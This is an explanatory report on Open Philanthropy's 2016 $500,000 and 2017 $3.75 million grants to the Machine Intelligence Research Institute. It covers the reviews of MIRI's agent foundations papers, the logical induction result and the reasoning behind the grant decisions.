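# Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

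## What Open Philanthropy concluded about MIRI in 2016

In October 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker, recommended $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that does mathematical research on the risks of advanced AI. A year earlier it had examined MIRI's research closely and been mostly unconvinced, but had still recommended $500,000. Open Philanthropy justified the 2017 grant largely by citing what had changed since 2016.

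### The two organisations

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures funds most of them. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By its own count, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

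MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It mainly wrote about AI risk for the public and co-hosted a conference until 2013, when it took its present name and turned to technical research. By 2016 it was spending about $2 million a year. It is outside mainstream academia and belongs to the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its main concern is the value alignment problem, which is how to build a machine more capable than its makers that still pursues goals they would endorse.

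MIRI's main research programme was called agent foundations. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that testing alone could never justify trust in a smarter-than-human system, since it might find strategies that nobody had thought to test. Designers would also need a formal account of the problem the system is supposed to solve. They drew an analogy to chess, where Claude Shannon in 1950 described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. Nobody can run that search on a full game, but programmers can use it to understand what a practical chess heuristic is approximating. MIRI wanted a similar description of ideal reasoning in general.

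The largest part of the programme, "highly reliable agent design", covered four topics: how an agent should model a world that contains it, how it should choose between actions, how it should reason about agents smarter than itself, and logical uncertainty. Most of the 2016 review concerned the last topic. Logical uncertainty is ignorance about things that logic already settles but that the reasoner has not had time to work out. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a ball dropped into a box that holds a complicated machine and has two exits. Someone with the machine's full blueprint could in principle work out where the ball will emerge, but in practice she may have no idea. Standard probability theory assumes that she has already worked it out, so it gives her no odds to put on either exit.

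### How the review worked

MIRI's problems fit no established academic subfield, and Open Philanthropy found few people with clearly the right background to judge them. Nick Beckstead was the grant investigator, the staff member who examines a possible grant and makes the case for it. He asked MIRI for particularly noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and five went forward:

- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, 2015), on software that can reason about proofs in its own logic.
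- "Optimal Predictors" (Vadim Kosoy, 2015), an unfinished draft on approximation.
- "Inductive Coherence" (Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, 2016), on probabilities for mathematical statements that respect the logical relations between them.
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" (Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, 2016), on predicting computations that take longer and longer to finish.
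- An unpublished result on logical induction, which MIRI presented in person and asked the funder to keep confidential.

All the papers but the first dealt with logical uncertainty. The selection leaned towards work by newer staff. Open Philanthropy had asked for this because it wanted to know what one more hire would add. Older papers might also have included joint work with Paul Christiano, who was one of the reviewers.

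Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were the AI researchers Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the first four papers in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight outsiders, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Beckstead asked the outsiders to judge the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning. He asked the advisors to judge how far the work advanced MIRI's own agenda and, separately, how helpful more work like it would be in addressing AI risk. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and had many conversations with MIRI staff as he did so. At the end, Beckstead, Dewey, executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisors met for a full day to compare impressions.

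This is a lot of effort for a grant of this size, and it is hard to argue that Open Philanthropy did not consider MIRI's case.

### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy described the work as technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda. The advisors estimated that the five results together represented roughly what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They thought a student with a supervisor would get substantially further in the same time. The comparison is harsh, but it covers only five results, from a selection that favoured recent hires, so it is weaker evidence about MIRI's output as a whole than it sounds.

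Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the exception. It concerns a program that may replace itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program has no straightforward way to rely on proofs written in its own logic. Fallenstein and Kumar addressed this by assuming that extremely large sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. Each additional one allows one more round in which a system can verify its successor. They then implemented this approach in HOL, a logic that several proof-checking programs use. Open Philanthropy published the reviews of this and the other two finished papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background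 to begin such a project at once, but added that any of them could probably finish the implementation in well under a year, and that nobody had yet tried the approach on an actual self-updating program.

One advisor called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. They expected real AI systems to run on heuristics and to use logic only where it helped.

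"Inductive Coherence" did less well. One outside reviewer illustrated the problem it addresses with a digit of pi so far out that nobody has computed it. A sensible person puts the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten. Under standard probability theory, the chance must be 0 or 1, since the answer is fixed. No program can compute a fully consistent set of probabilities for every statement of arithmetic, so Garrabrant and his colleagues defined a program whose estimates settle towards such a set as it gets more time, with some extra conditions on how they behave before then. The other outside reviewer objected that the algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially, that a user who stops it early probably cannot tell how far off the estimate is, and that nobody had explained why these extra conditions were the right ones. An advisor made a related point about safety, which was that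 a system could fully meet the definition and still be certain of something it had not proved, provided that more computing time would eventually correct it.

"Asymptotic Convergence" fared worst. The paper is about a forecaster who learns the answers only after growing delays. In general, no method can predict as well as the best available expert under such conditions, but the paper's algorithm does so in the long run if one of the experts already makes the best possible predictions. According to one reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection, any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could get the main results in a day or two. The other reviewer estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write out a correct proof, and reported gaps in a lemma that the main theorem depends on. Both estimates are unflattering, but they differ enough to cast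 some doubt on the precision of the whole exercise.

The advisors generally did not think that solving the agent foundations problems would be crucial to reducing AI risk. Some thought that solutions would help but be hard to reach. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund.

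It called that conclusion particularly tentative. Some advisors thought that versions of MIRI's approach could have significant value if pursued effectively, and Christiano, who had been thinking about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Outsiders can check this part of the assessment least, because Open Philanthropy published only its main views on relevance and promised the detailed reasoning for later.

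### MIRI's replies

In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and the criticisms as reasonable, and said it would take longer conversations to settle the points where it disagreed. It was not surprised. Before the papers went out, Beckstead had asked Soares, MIRI's executive director, to forecast the reception, and the forecasts are in an appendix to Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. For the outside reviewers they came out like this:

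| Paper | "Bad" | "Meh" | "Good" | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Lukewarm |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | Mostly negative |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressed |

That is a decent record, and the one clear miss was a result better for MIRI than predicted. However, Soares also wrote that serious technical flaws would surprise him, and one reviewer thought they had found some. Soares conceded that the proof in question was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications.

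MIRI had also made a broader prediction that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, without far more back-and-forth than they had time for. This may well be true, but it is uncomfortable for a funder, because if experts will be unimpressed by good and bad work alike, there is little point in asking them. Open Philanthropy answered that it saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having.

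Soares agreed that neither of the two Garrabrant papers was very compelling alone. MIRI was interested in them as a pair. One gave a way to respect logical relations between statements, the other gave a way to respect observed patterns, and the obvious methods for doing each turned out to be incompatible. Working on this incompatibility had led to the unpublished logical induction result. The complaints about running time did not persuade Soares, because MIRI was starting from ideal methods that no computer can run, and he counted even an algorithm far too slow to use as progress from there.

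Soares also agreed with the advisors that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He saw two other disagreements with them, which reviews of individual papers could not settle. He thought it much harder than they did to make a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he was more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI comes first. When one advisor cited a fix for overconfidence in a popular learning algorithm as an example of the work that safety needed, Soares said that this was worth doing but that the machine learning field would do it without MIRI.

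In October 2016, during MIRI's annual fundraiser, a critic on an online forum for effective altruists told Soares that MIRI seemed to have submitted some of its less impressive papers, a strange mistake for a group whose technical quality people doubted. The critic thought a simpler explanation for the reviews was that the research was not that good, rather than that the reviewers had failed to understand MIRI. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, so it could hardly have had more sympathetic reviewers.

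Soares blamed an honest miscommunication. He had meant his low forecasts as a warning that the reviewed papers were poor evidence about MIRI's technical ability. He believed Open Philanthropy's staff had heard only that the outside reviews would be poor evidence, and so gave the advisors' reviews significant weight. He also blamed himself for explaining the agenda badly to Dewey. MIRI had put out only ten papers on its agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, and Open Philanthropy had its own constraints on which it would take. MIRI had offered a paper on the "grain of truth" problem, a game theory puzzle about agents that must model one another, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. Soares had given that paper at least a 40% chance of a "good" rating from outsiders, higher than for any of the papers that were reviewed.

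The written record mostly supports Soares's account of how the papers were selected. A better selection might have made the verdict on technical quality less negative, but it is much less likely to have changed the verdict on relevance, because even the paper that impressed everyone did poorly there.

### Why $500,000, and why no more

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) reports that MIRI received the money in August 2016 as general support, which it could spend on any of its work. It was the largest grant MIRI had received. Given the reviews, it is puzzling that MIRI got a grant at all.

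Open Philanthropy supported MIRI in large part because it did not fully trust its own judgement of the research. MIRI had worked on the technical side of AI risk for many years while few others did, and few people were qualified to evaluate its work. Open Philanthropy could support the research without thinking it was probably good, because funding it could be very valuable if it was better than it looked, especially since traditional funders were unlikely to step in.

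Other reasons for the grant had little to do with the five papers. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about how hard safety would be, and Open Philanthropy wanted some people in the field who focused on how standard approaches might fail. It expected the grant to add to the supply of safety researchers without drawing them away from better places. MIRI had also announced in May 2016 that it would start a second agenda closer to current machine learning. That agenda might turn out better, but Open Philanthropy had hardly any work from it to review. And MIRI had been writing about the value alignment problem in depth since 2001, when almost nobody else was. The advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that this early work deserved some support in its own right.

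A small part of the sum was in effect a payment for taking part in the evaluation. GiveWell sometimes gave charities "participation grants" for the time they spent being evaluated, and MIRI's senior staff had put in several times as much effort as those grants usually involved.

The alternative was about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy turned this down mainly because it had doubts about the research, which was MIRI's core work. It also objected that MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience with machine learning, and it believed that their undiplomatic way of communicating had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk. In 2017, Open Philanthropy added that a large grant might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended,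 because it had made few grants in the field when it made the decision.

Open Philanthropy's staff thought a case could be made for anything from nothing to the full $1.5 million a year, and they chose $500,000 because it best signalled their attitude. They expected to recommend about that much for good, though not the very best, academic groups in the field. They added that they did not rate MIRI's research alone that highly, and that its other contributions made up a good part of the value.

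Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, since most of its open questions would take longer than that to answer. It planned a more thorough reassessment after two years. To renew then, it would probably need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case that agent foundations research was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. If no stronger case for the research appeared within two to three years, it expected to stop funding MIRI.

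## The logical induction paper and the outside review of it

The 2016 assessment barely covered logical induction, the result that MIRI thought most impressive. No outside reviewer judged it. Dewey and Christiano wrote reviews after hearing MIRI's presentation, and Open Philanthropy said it would remain substantially uncertain until it had a paper to study. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues published the paper, *Logical Induction*, in September 2016, a month after MIRI received the first grant. The paper defines a standard for reasoning about unproved mathematics and proves that a computer program can meet that standard.

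### Beliefs as market prices

The standard adapts an old argument about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from anyone whose odds break them. But the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the bettor has not worked out, so nobody is safe without knowing every consequence of what they believe. Garrabrant and his colleagues required only that their reasoner be safe from bookmakers who can work out their bets reasonably fast.

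In the paper's set-up, every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every share and has to buy or sell at that price, so a price of $0.50 expresses a belief of 50%. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. Programs called "traders" take the place of the bookmakers. They look at the prices so far and place orders. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to prepare its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

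A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profit at limited risk. The test is to value its holdings each day under every assignment of true and false that is consistent, by elementary logic, with what the prover has proved so far. The trader passes if, over all the days, these valuations never fall below some fixed floor but eventually rise past any ceiling. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a sequence of prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

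Under this test a trader can profit even from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose it buys ten shares of one statement at $0.20 and ten of another at $0.30, for $5 in total. If the prover then shows that at least one of the statements is true, the bundle is worth at least $10, even if no proof ever shows which one. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that this separates the method from a simple prediction market on what a theorem prover will prove. The probabilities of a statement and its negation can add up to 1 even when neither has a proof.

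### A worked example

Suppose a market prices a long list of statements, each saying that some very distant digit of pi is a 7. About one in ten is true. Suppose also that no fast program can pick out a part of the list where the proportion is different. If the market keeps pricing these statements at $0.50, a trader can sell one share in each of 1,000 of them and take in $500. About 100 turn out to be true and cost the trader $1 each, so it ends up about $400 ahead without knowing anything about which digits are 7s.

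If the trader sold all 1,000 shares before the prover had settled any of the statements, it would face a possible loss of $500, because no one could yet rule out that every statement was true. A trader that kept increasing its exposure this way would break the limit on risk, since its possible losses would be unlimited, and it would not count as exploiting the market. The trader in the paper's proof therefore never has more than one share's worth of unsettled bets, and it waits for old bets to resolve before making new ones. This may be extremely slow, but the profit still grows without limit. The trader would still make a cent per share at a price of $0.11, and a trader could profit by buying at any price below $0.10, so the prices have to approach $0.10.

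Showing that an algorithm can satisfy this criterion is much harder than stating it. The paper's algorithm goes through all the efficient traders, taking one more into account each day. It caps how much each can lose and gives later ones less weight, so that together they form a fund with limited losses. It then sets the day's prices so that the fund can make almost nothing, however the statements turn out. No efficient trader can exploit the market, because if one could, the fund could too.

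Such prices exist only because traders must respond smoothly to prices. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below $0.50. A trader that bought whenever the price was below $0.50 and sold otherwise would make money at any price. If its orders have to change gradually with the price, there is some price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does not trade.

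### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their method to have two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. In words, the main theorems are these:

- The price of every statement settles down to a limit, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If a price swung back and forth forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.
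- Prices run ahead of proofs. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even when its proof would take vastly longer to find.
- If exactly one of several statements must be true, their prices come to add up to $1 before anyone knows which one it is.
- A statement that the prover's axioms can neither prove nor refute ends up with a price strictly between $0 and $1.
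- The reasoner comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current prices, and to trust its future prices more than its present ones.

"Logical Induction" is a real advance on the papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016. It achieves the combination that Soares had wanted from the two Garrabrant papers. The conditions in "Inductive Coherence" that one outside reviewer had found unexplained now follow from a single requirement that is fairly easy to motivate.

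### What it cannot do

The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the theorems give no limit on how long that takes. Someone could take a logical inductor, set every price to zero on day 23, and still have a logical inductor. So the advisor's complaint about unproved certainties in "Inductive Coherence" applies here too.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can compute, for every provable statement, a day by which its price will be close to $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given statement has a proof, which is known to be impossible.

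The algorithm is also impractically slow. Its inventors call the running time "abysmal" and say they do not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare the method to Solomonoff induction, an ideal way of predicting data that no computer can run. Its basic idea of pooling many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. The inventors hoped logical induction would have useful approximations too, but had not tested any.

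Two other gaps matter more for AI safety. Nobody can direct a logical inductor to think about a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. And the paper doesn't guarantee that an inductor gives sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. MIRI wanted such answers for its work on decisions, because an agent choosing between actions has to consider what would happen if it took the ones it won't take. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), adds that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent, which is a bit awkward for a research programme meant to make machine reasoning easier to understand.

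Theorists have continued to use the result. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) groups it with the Boundedly Rational Inductive Agent, a later design for making choices rather than forming beliefs, in which the highest-bidding trader makes each decision. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, discusses it in connection with programs that cooperate with each other only if they can prove that the other will cooperate. Such a proof is either found in the time allowed or not, and logical induction offers degrees of belief for the cases in between. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) also cites it. Most of this work appeared too late to help a funder deciding in 2017.

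### The anonymous reviewer

In its autumn 2016 fundraiser, MIRI pointed donors to discussions of the paper on two mathematics blogs. A critic on the effective altruism forum remarked that the people blogging about the paper were former MIRI staff or already in MIRI's sphere of influence. MIRI lacked praise from someone whose standing did not depend on it. The critic also had a $1,000 bet, at even odds, with the researcher Carl Shulman over whether Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be more favourable.

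By October 2017 it had some. When Open Philanthropy recommended that Good Ventures give MIRI a much larger grant, it attributed the change largely to a very positive review of the logical induction work by a machine learning researcher. (It also worried less by then about seeming to endorse MIRI.) It did not name the reviewer, but said that this person met three criteria:

- they are interested in AI safety;
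- at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors rates them as an outstanding researcher;
- the machine learning community generally regards them as outstanding.

Previously, it had found nobody who met these criteria to a comparable extent and was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research.

Very little else about the review is public. Open Philanthropy did not publish it, although it had published the 2016 reviews. In its write-up, it did not state how many people it asked, what it asked them, whether the reviewer had ties to MIRI, or whether the reviewer had checked the proofs. It is also unclear whether the reviewer was praising the mathematics, its usefulness for safety, or both.

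The criteria are sensible. Someone who cares about AI safety is more likely to see what MIRI was trying to do, and someone with a strong reputation in machine learning has little need to flatter a small nonprofit. However, an interest in safety probably makes a reader more sympathetic than average, and an outstanding machine learning researcher may not be a good judge of this paper, which draws heavily on logic and the theory of computation.

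### How much one keen reader can show

A bigger problem is that a funder that keeps looking for an enthusiast will probably find one. How much this matters depends on how many people it asks. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each qualified reader has a 50% chance of being keen on strong work and a 10% chance of being keen on weak work, and that readers decide independently.

| Readers asked | Chance of at least one keen reader if the work is strong | Chance if it is weak | Odds in favour of "strong" |
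|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | about 3 to 1 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | about 1.5 to 1 |

Someone initially 20% confident that the work was strong would become about 56% confident if the only reader asked was keen. If they knew only that at least one of ten readers was keen, their confidence would rise to about 28%. Exactly one keen reader out of ten would be about 40 times as likely if the work were weak as if it were strong.

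Nobody outside Open Philanthropy can say which of these cases is closest to what happened. It may have asked only one person. The lukewarm reviewers of 2016 do not count as failed attempts, since they were reading other papers. But Open Philanthropy said it previously could not find anyone comparably enthusiastic, which suggests that it did at least some looking. It could easily have published the number of people it asked without identifying anyone.

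Open Philanthropy drew a fairly modest conclusion. It said that the balance of its advisors' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But it saw a "much more robust" case than before that the research had a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable, given how different it was from other safety work. One excellent researcher's excitement about an unusual idea is much better evidence that the idea has such a chance than that it is probably right. Open Philanthropy also said that it would not generally make a comparable grant to any lab because of such a review alone.

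### Good mathematics and safer AI

A deep theorem does not necessarily make AI safer, and supporters of agent foundations have not always agreed on how the work is supposed to help. Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguished four cases for it in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*. The weakest is that the research is of some use for safety, whether or not other research is more useful. The next is that researchers must become less confused about what an agent is before they can make one safe. The two most ambitious are that a precise theory of rationality would let people build a safe system from the ground up, and that it would let them predict how any AI system will behave. Logical induction could easily support the modest cases without coming close to supporting the ambitious ones.

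Dewey addressed usefulness in a 2017 essay. He presented it as his own current view and said that colleagues, advisors and MIRI staff had disagreed with parts of it. He accepted much of MIRI's case, agreeing that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should worry about any advanced system they could not describe well enough to trust.

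He doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would supply the description. He could find no example of anyone using a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that one such theory, AIXI, was a useful source of inspiration. He thought logical uncertainty might play a similar role, but this is a much weaker claim than MIRI's. He also thought that a really promising programme would have won over more AI researchers by now. For these reasons, he gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming little other alignment research.

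He then halved it to about 10%, because he thought other research was more promising. Following Christiano, he favoured training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people when a situation is unfamiliar. If that worked, MIRI's theory would add little. He thought it possible but unlikely that some part of the theory, such as logical uncertainty, would be necessary for reliability.

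Soares replied that Dewey had summarised MIRI's reasons decently, but he was more worried about early design choices that look small and make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a minor decision from the early 1970s that was still causing security holes decades later. Any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will be uncertain about logic as well as facts, and Soares expected that designers who understood only uncertainty about facts would have to rely on guesswork. MIRI worked on logical uncertainty for this reason, rather than to prevent a specific disaster. He thought AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, and he considered Bayesian probability a better precedent because it helps people justify and design practical methods.

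Dewey found part of this confusing and asked which failures the research would prevent. MIRI answered that it expected a better basic understanding to help with many kinds of failure at once, and that individual problems on its agenda rarely correspond to individual failures. That position is coherent but very hard to test, and the Bayesian precedent shows only that basic theory sometimes turns out to be useful.

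The anonymous review bears on one of Dewey's doubts, the shortage of strong advocates among AI researchers. He had written that he did not know how many it would take to change his mind, and that much would depend on who they were and why they were interested. As far as the public record shows, the review does not affect his other two doubts. Even with all three, a 10% chance was enough to make Dewey excited about supporting some of the work, because few others would pay for it. He was ambivalent, though, about paying for MIRI to do more of it than it already did.

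## The October 2017 grant: reasons, terms and disclosed relationships

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended that Good Ventures give MIRI $3.75 million over three years, seven and a half times the 2016 grant. As in 2016, the money was for general support and Beckstead was the grant investigator. MIRI expected to spend most of it on salaries.

### What changed and what did not

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for renewing and increasing its support sooner than it had expected. It had received the anonymous researcher's very positive review of logical induction, and it had made enough other AI grants that a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

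Most of Open Philanthropy's other views stayed the same. On balance, it was still "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". It did not say that its advisors had changed their minds, or that solving the problems MIRI worked on now looked more important for AI safety. It treated the review as a large addition to the reasons it had given for the 2016 grant.

The case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable had improved since 2016. At that time it rested mostly on how few people could judge the work, an argument that applies equally well to any obscure research programme. By 2017, a well-qualified person had looked at part of the work and thought highly of it, which is a reason to bet on MIRI in particular.

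### Betting on a small chance

Open Philanthropy was comfortable with grants that would probably fail. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", it compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of doing nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so Open Philanthropy would consider them equally promising. It suspects that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does. One of its examples is the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution.

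On this view, a funder can stay sceptical and still give much more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research programme has a 1% chance of producing benefits worth $500 million and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected benefit is $5 million. If a good review raises the chance to 4%, the expected benefit rises to $20 million, although the programme will still very probably fail.

This calculation leaves out whether more money makes success more likely. If MIRI would have made the same discoveries on its old budget, a larger grant would achieve nothing. Open Philanthropy did not publish an estimate of the chance of success or of how much the extra money would raise it.

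The essay also helps explain why one review counted for so much. Open Philanthropy did not think it needed most experts to agree with it, but it thought it would be a bad sign if none did. When experts disagreed, it wanted to be free to side with some of them. In 2016, its most favourable advisor was Christiano, who had worked with MIRI himself, and the review gave Open Philanthropy someone else to side with.

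An obvious objection is that a small chance of a huge benefit can justify almost anything. Luke Muehlhauser (2017), who worked at Open Philanthropy, discussed an example called Pascal's Mugging in *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*. A stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magic powers to help trillions of beings. Someone who is 99.99999% sure that the promise is false still gives it a one in ten million chance of being true. With one trillion beings at stake, that is 100,000 beings helped on average for five dollars, a far better deal than any real charity offers, yet most people would refuse. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy did not yet have a fully satisfactory answer. He worried that looking inward for a probability stops working in cases like this, and even for more ordinary questions such as when transformative AI will arrive.

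MIRI's case is much less extreme. Dewey estimated the chance at about 10%, the same as in the essay's example. But Open Philanthropy never said what it meant by a "nontrivial" chance, and a 0.1% chance would justify a very different grant from a 10% chance.

High stakes also don't help a funder choose between AI safety groups. If human survival is at stake, every group can claim that a small chance of success is worth funding, so the funder has to compare their chances. MIRI's research was very different from other safety work, and that matters in this comparison. Extra money for a popular approach adds a little to what many people are already doing, while MIRI might find something that nobody else would look for.

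A gamble can also do harm, and the essay recommends considering the worst plausible outcome as well as the best. Open Philanthropy had worried in 2016 that MIRI was putting mainstream researchers off the subject, but it did not mention this worry when it explained the 2017 grant.

### What a large grant signals

Outsiders had few other AI grants to compare with MIRI's in 2016, but they had more a year later. The table lists the AI grants of at least $1 million that Open Philanthropy awarded between August 2016 and August 2017, from data that Issa Rice posted as riceissa (2017).

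| Recipient | Amount | Award date |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.56 million | August 2016 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | $1.99 million | March 2017 |
| OpenAI | $30 million | March 2017 |
| UCLA School of Law | $1.54 million | May 2017 |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA) | $2.4 million | July 2017 |

The OpenAI grant was much larger than the others and had a different purpose. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to benefit mainly from a partnership in which Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Its advisors had thought MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help in that case, at least if transformative AI came from deep learning. To some extent, then, the two grants were bets on different futures, and the size of the OpenAI grant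 is a poor guide to how Open Philanthropy ranked MIRI against other research groups.

MIRI's grant is better compared with the smaller AI grants than with OpenAI's. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that Open Philanthropy recommended about $40 million in AI grants in 2017. Without OpenAI, that leaves about $10 million, and MIRI's grant was more than a third of it. Three grants for technical safety research, to MIRI, Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's lab at Stanford, came to $6.5 million, so MIRI got more than the two academic groups combined. In 2016, MIRI had received less than 5% of a total that Karnofsky put at about $11 million in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*.

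An outsider could therefore still have concluded that Open Philanthropy now rated MIRI's research highly. The scepticism Open Philanthropy published alongside the new grant probably did more to prevent this than the other grants did.

### Did MIRI pass the 2016 tests?

Strictly speaking, the demanding tests did not apply yet, since they were for the reassessment planned for 2018. But in 2016 Open Philanthropy had also said that it would probably increase its support if a strong argument emerged that MIRI's research was both relevant and technically impressive.

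The review clearly strengthened the case that MIRI's research was technically impressive, but there is no public sign that it strengthened the case for the research's relevance. MIRI could also have met Open Philanthropy's standard with impressive results from its machine learning agenda, but Open Philanthropy did not mention any in 2017. Open Philanthropy therefore increased its support on the basis of roughly half the evidence it had asked for.

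The grant funded MIRI through 2020, past both the planned reassessment and the point at which Open Philanthropy had expected to stop if it saw no stronger case. Open Philanthropy could still reassess MIRI in 2018, but by then it would already have recommended two more years of money. The longer commitment is defensible, since it is hard to hire researchers on one year's funding and Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that recurring support would help MIRI plan, but it did give up some leverage.

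### The terms

MIRI had given Open Philanthropy a conservative estimate of how much it could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the grant's $1.25 million a year was half of that estimate, so the full estimate was about $2.5 million a year, or $7.5 million in total. The 2016 grant had covered only about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget.

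The new grant was smaller per year than the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2016, and larger in total only because it ran for three years rather than two.

The increase depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half from other supporters. Open Philanthropy was open to giving more if MIRI could usefully spend more, if the extra spending looked valuable enough, and if other donors also gave more. For example, if MIRI found good uses for $3.5 million a year, Open Philanthropy could raise its share to $1.75 million, provided other donors gave the rest.

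Open Philanthropy usually tried not to provide more than half of a grantee's funding. Muehlhauser explained that an organisation that depends too heavily on one funder is "fragile". In a later interview, Karnofsky added that such a grantee is accountable to nobody else and worries about losing everything if it annoys its funder. He said that the one-half limit had never been strict, and that Open Philanthropy sometimes provided as much as 95%.

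Matching other donors also creates some odd incentives, which Muehlhauser listed among the problems Open Philanthropy had not solved. Donors who want MIRI to grow have a reason to give early, because each dollar allows Open Philanthropy to give another, while those who would rather let Open Philanthropy pay have a reason to wait, so that MIRI's funding gap looks larger than it is.

### Relationships between the funder and MIRI

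Open Philanthropy and MIRI had many ties through the effective altruism community. In 2016, Open Philanthropy listed some of them in a relationship disclosure, a statement of professional or personal ties between its staff or advisors and the grantee. It published no such disclosure with the 2017 grant.

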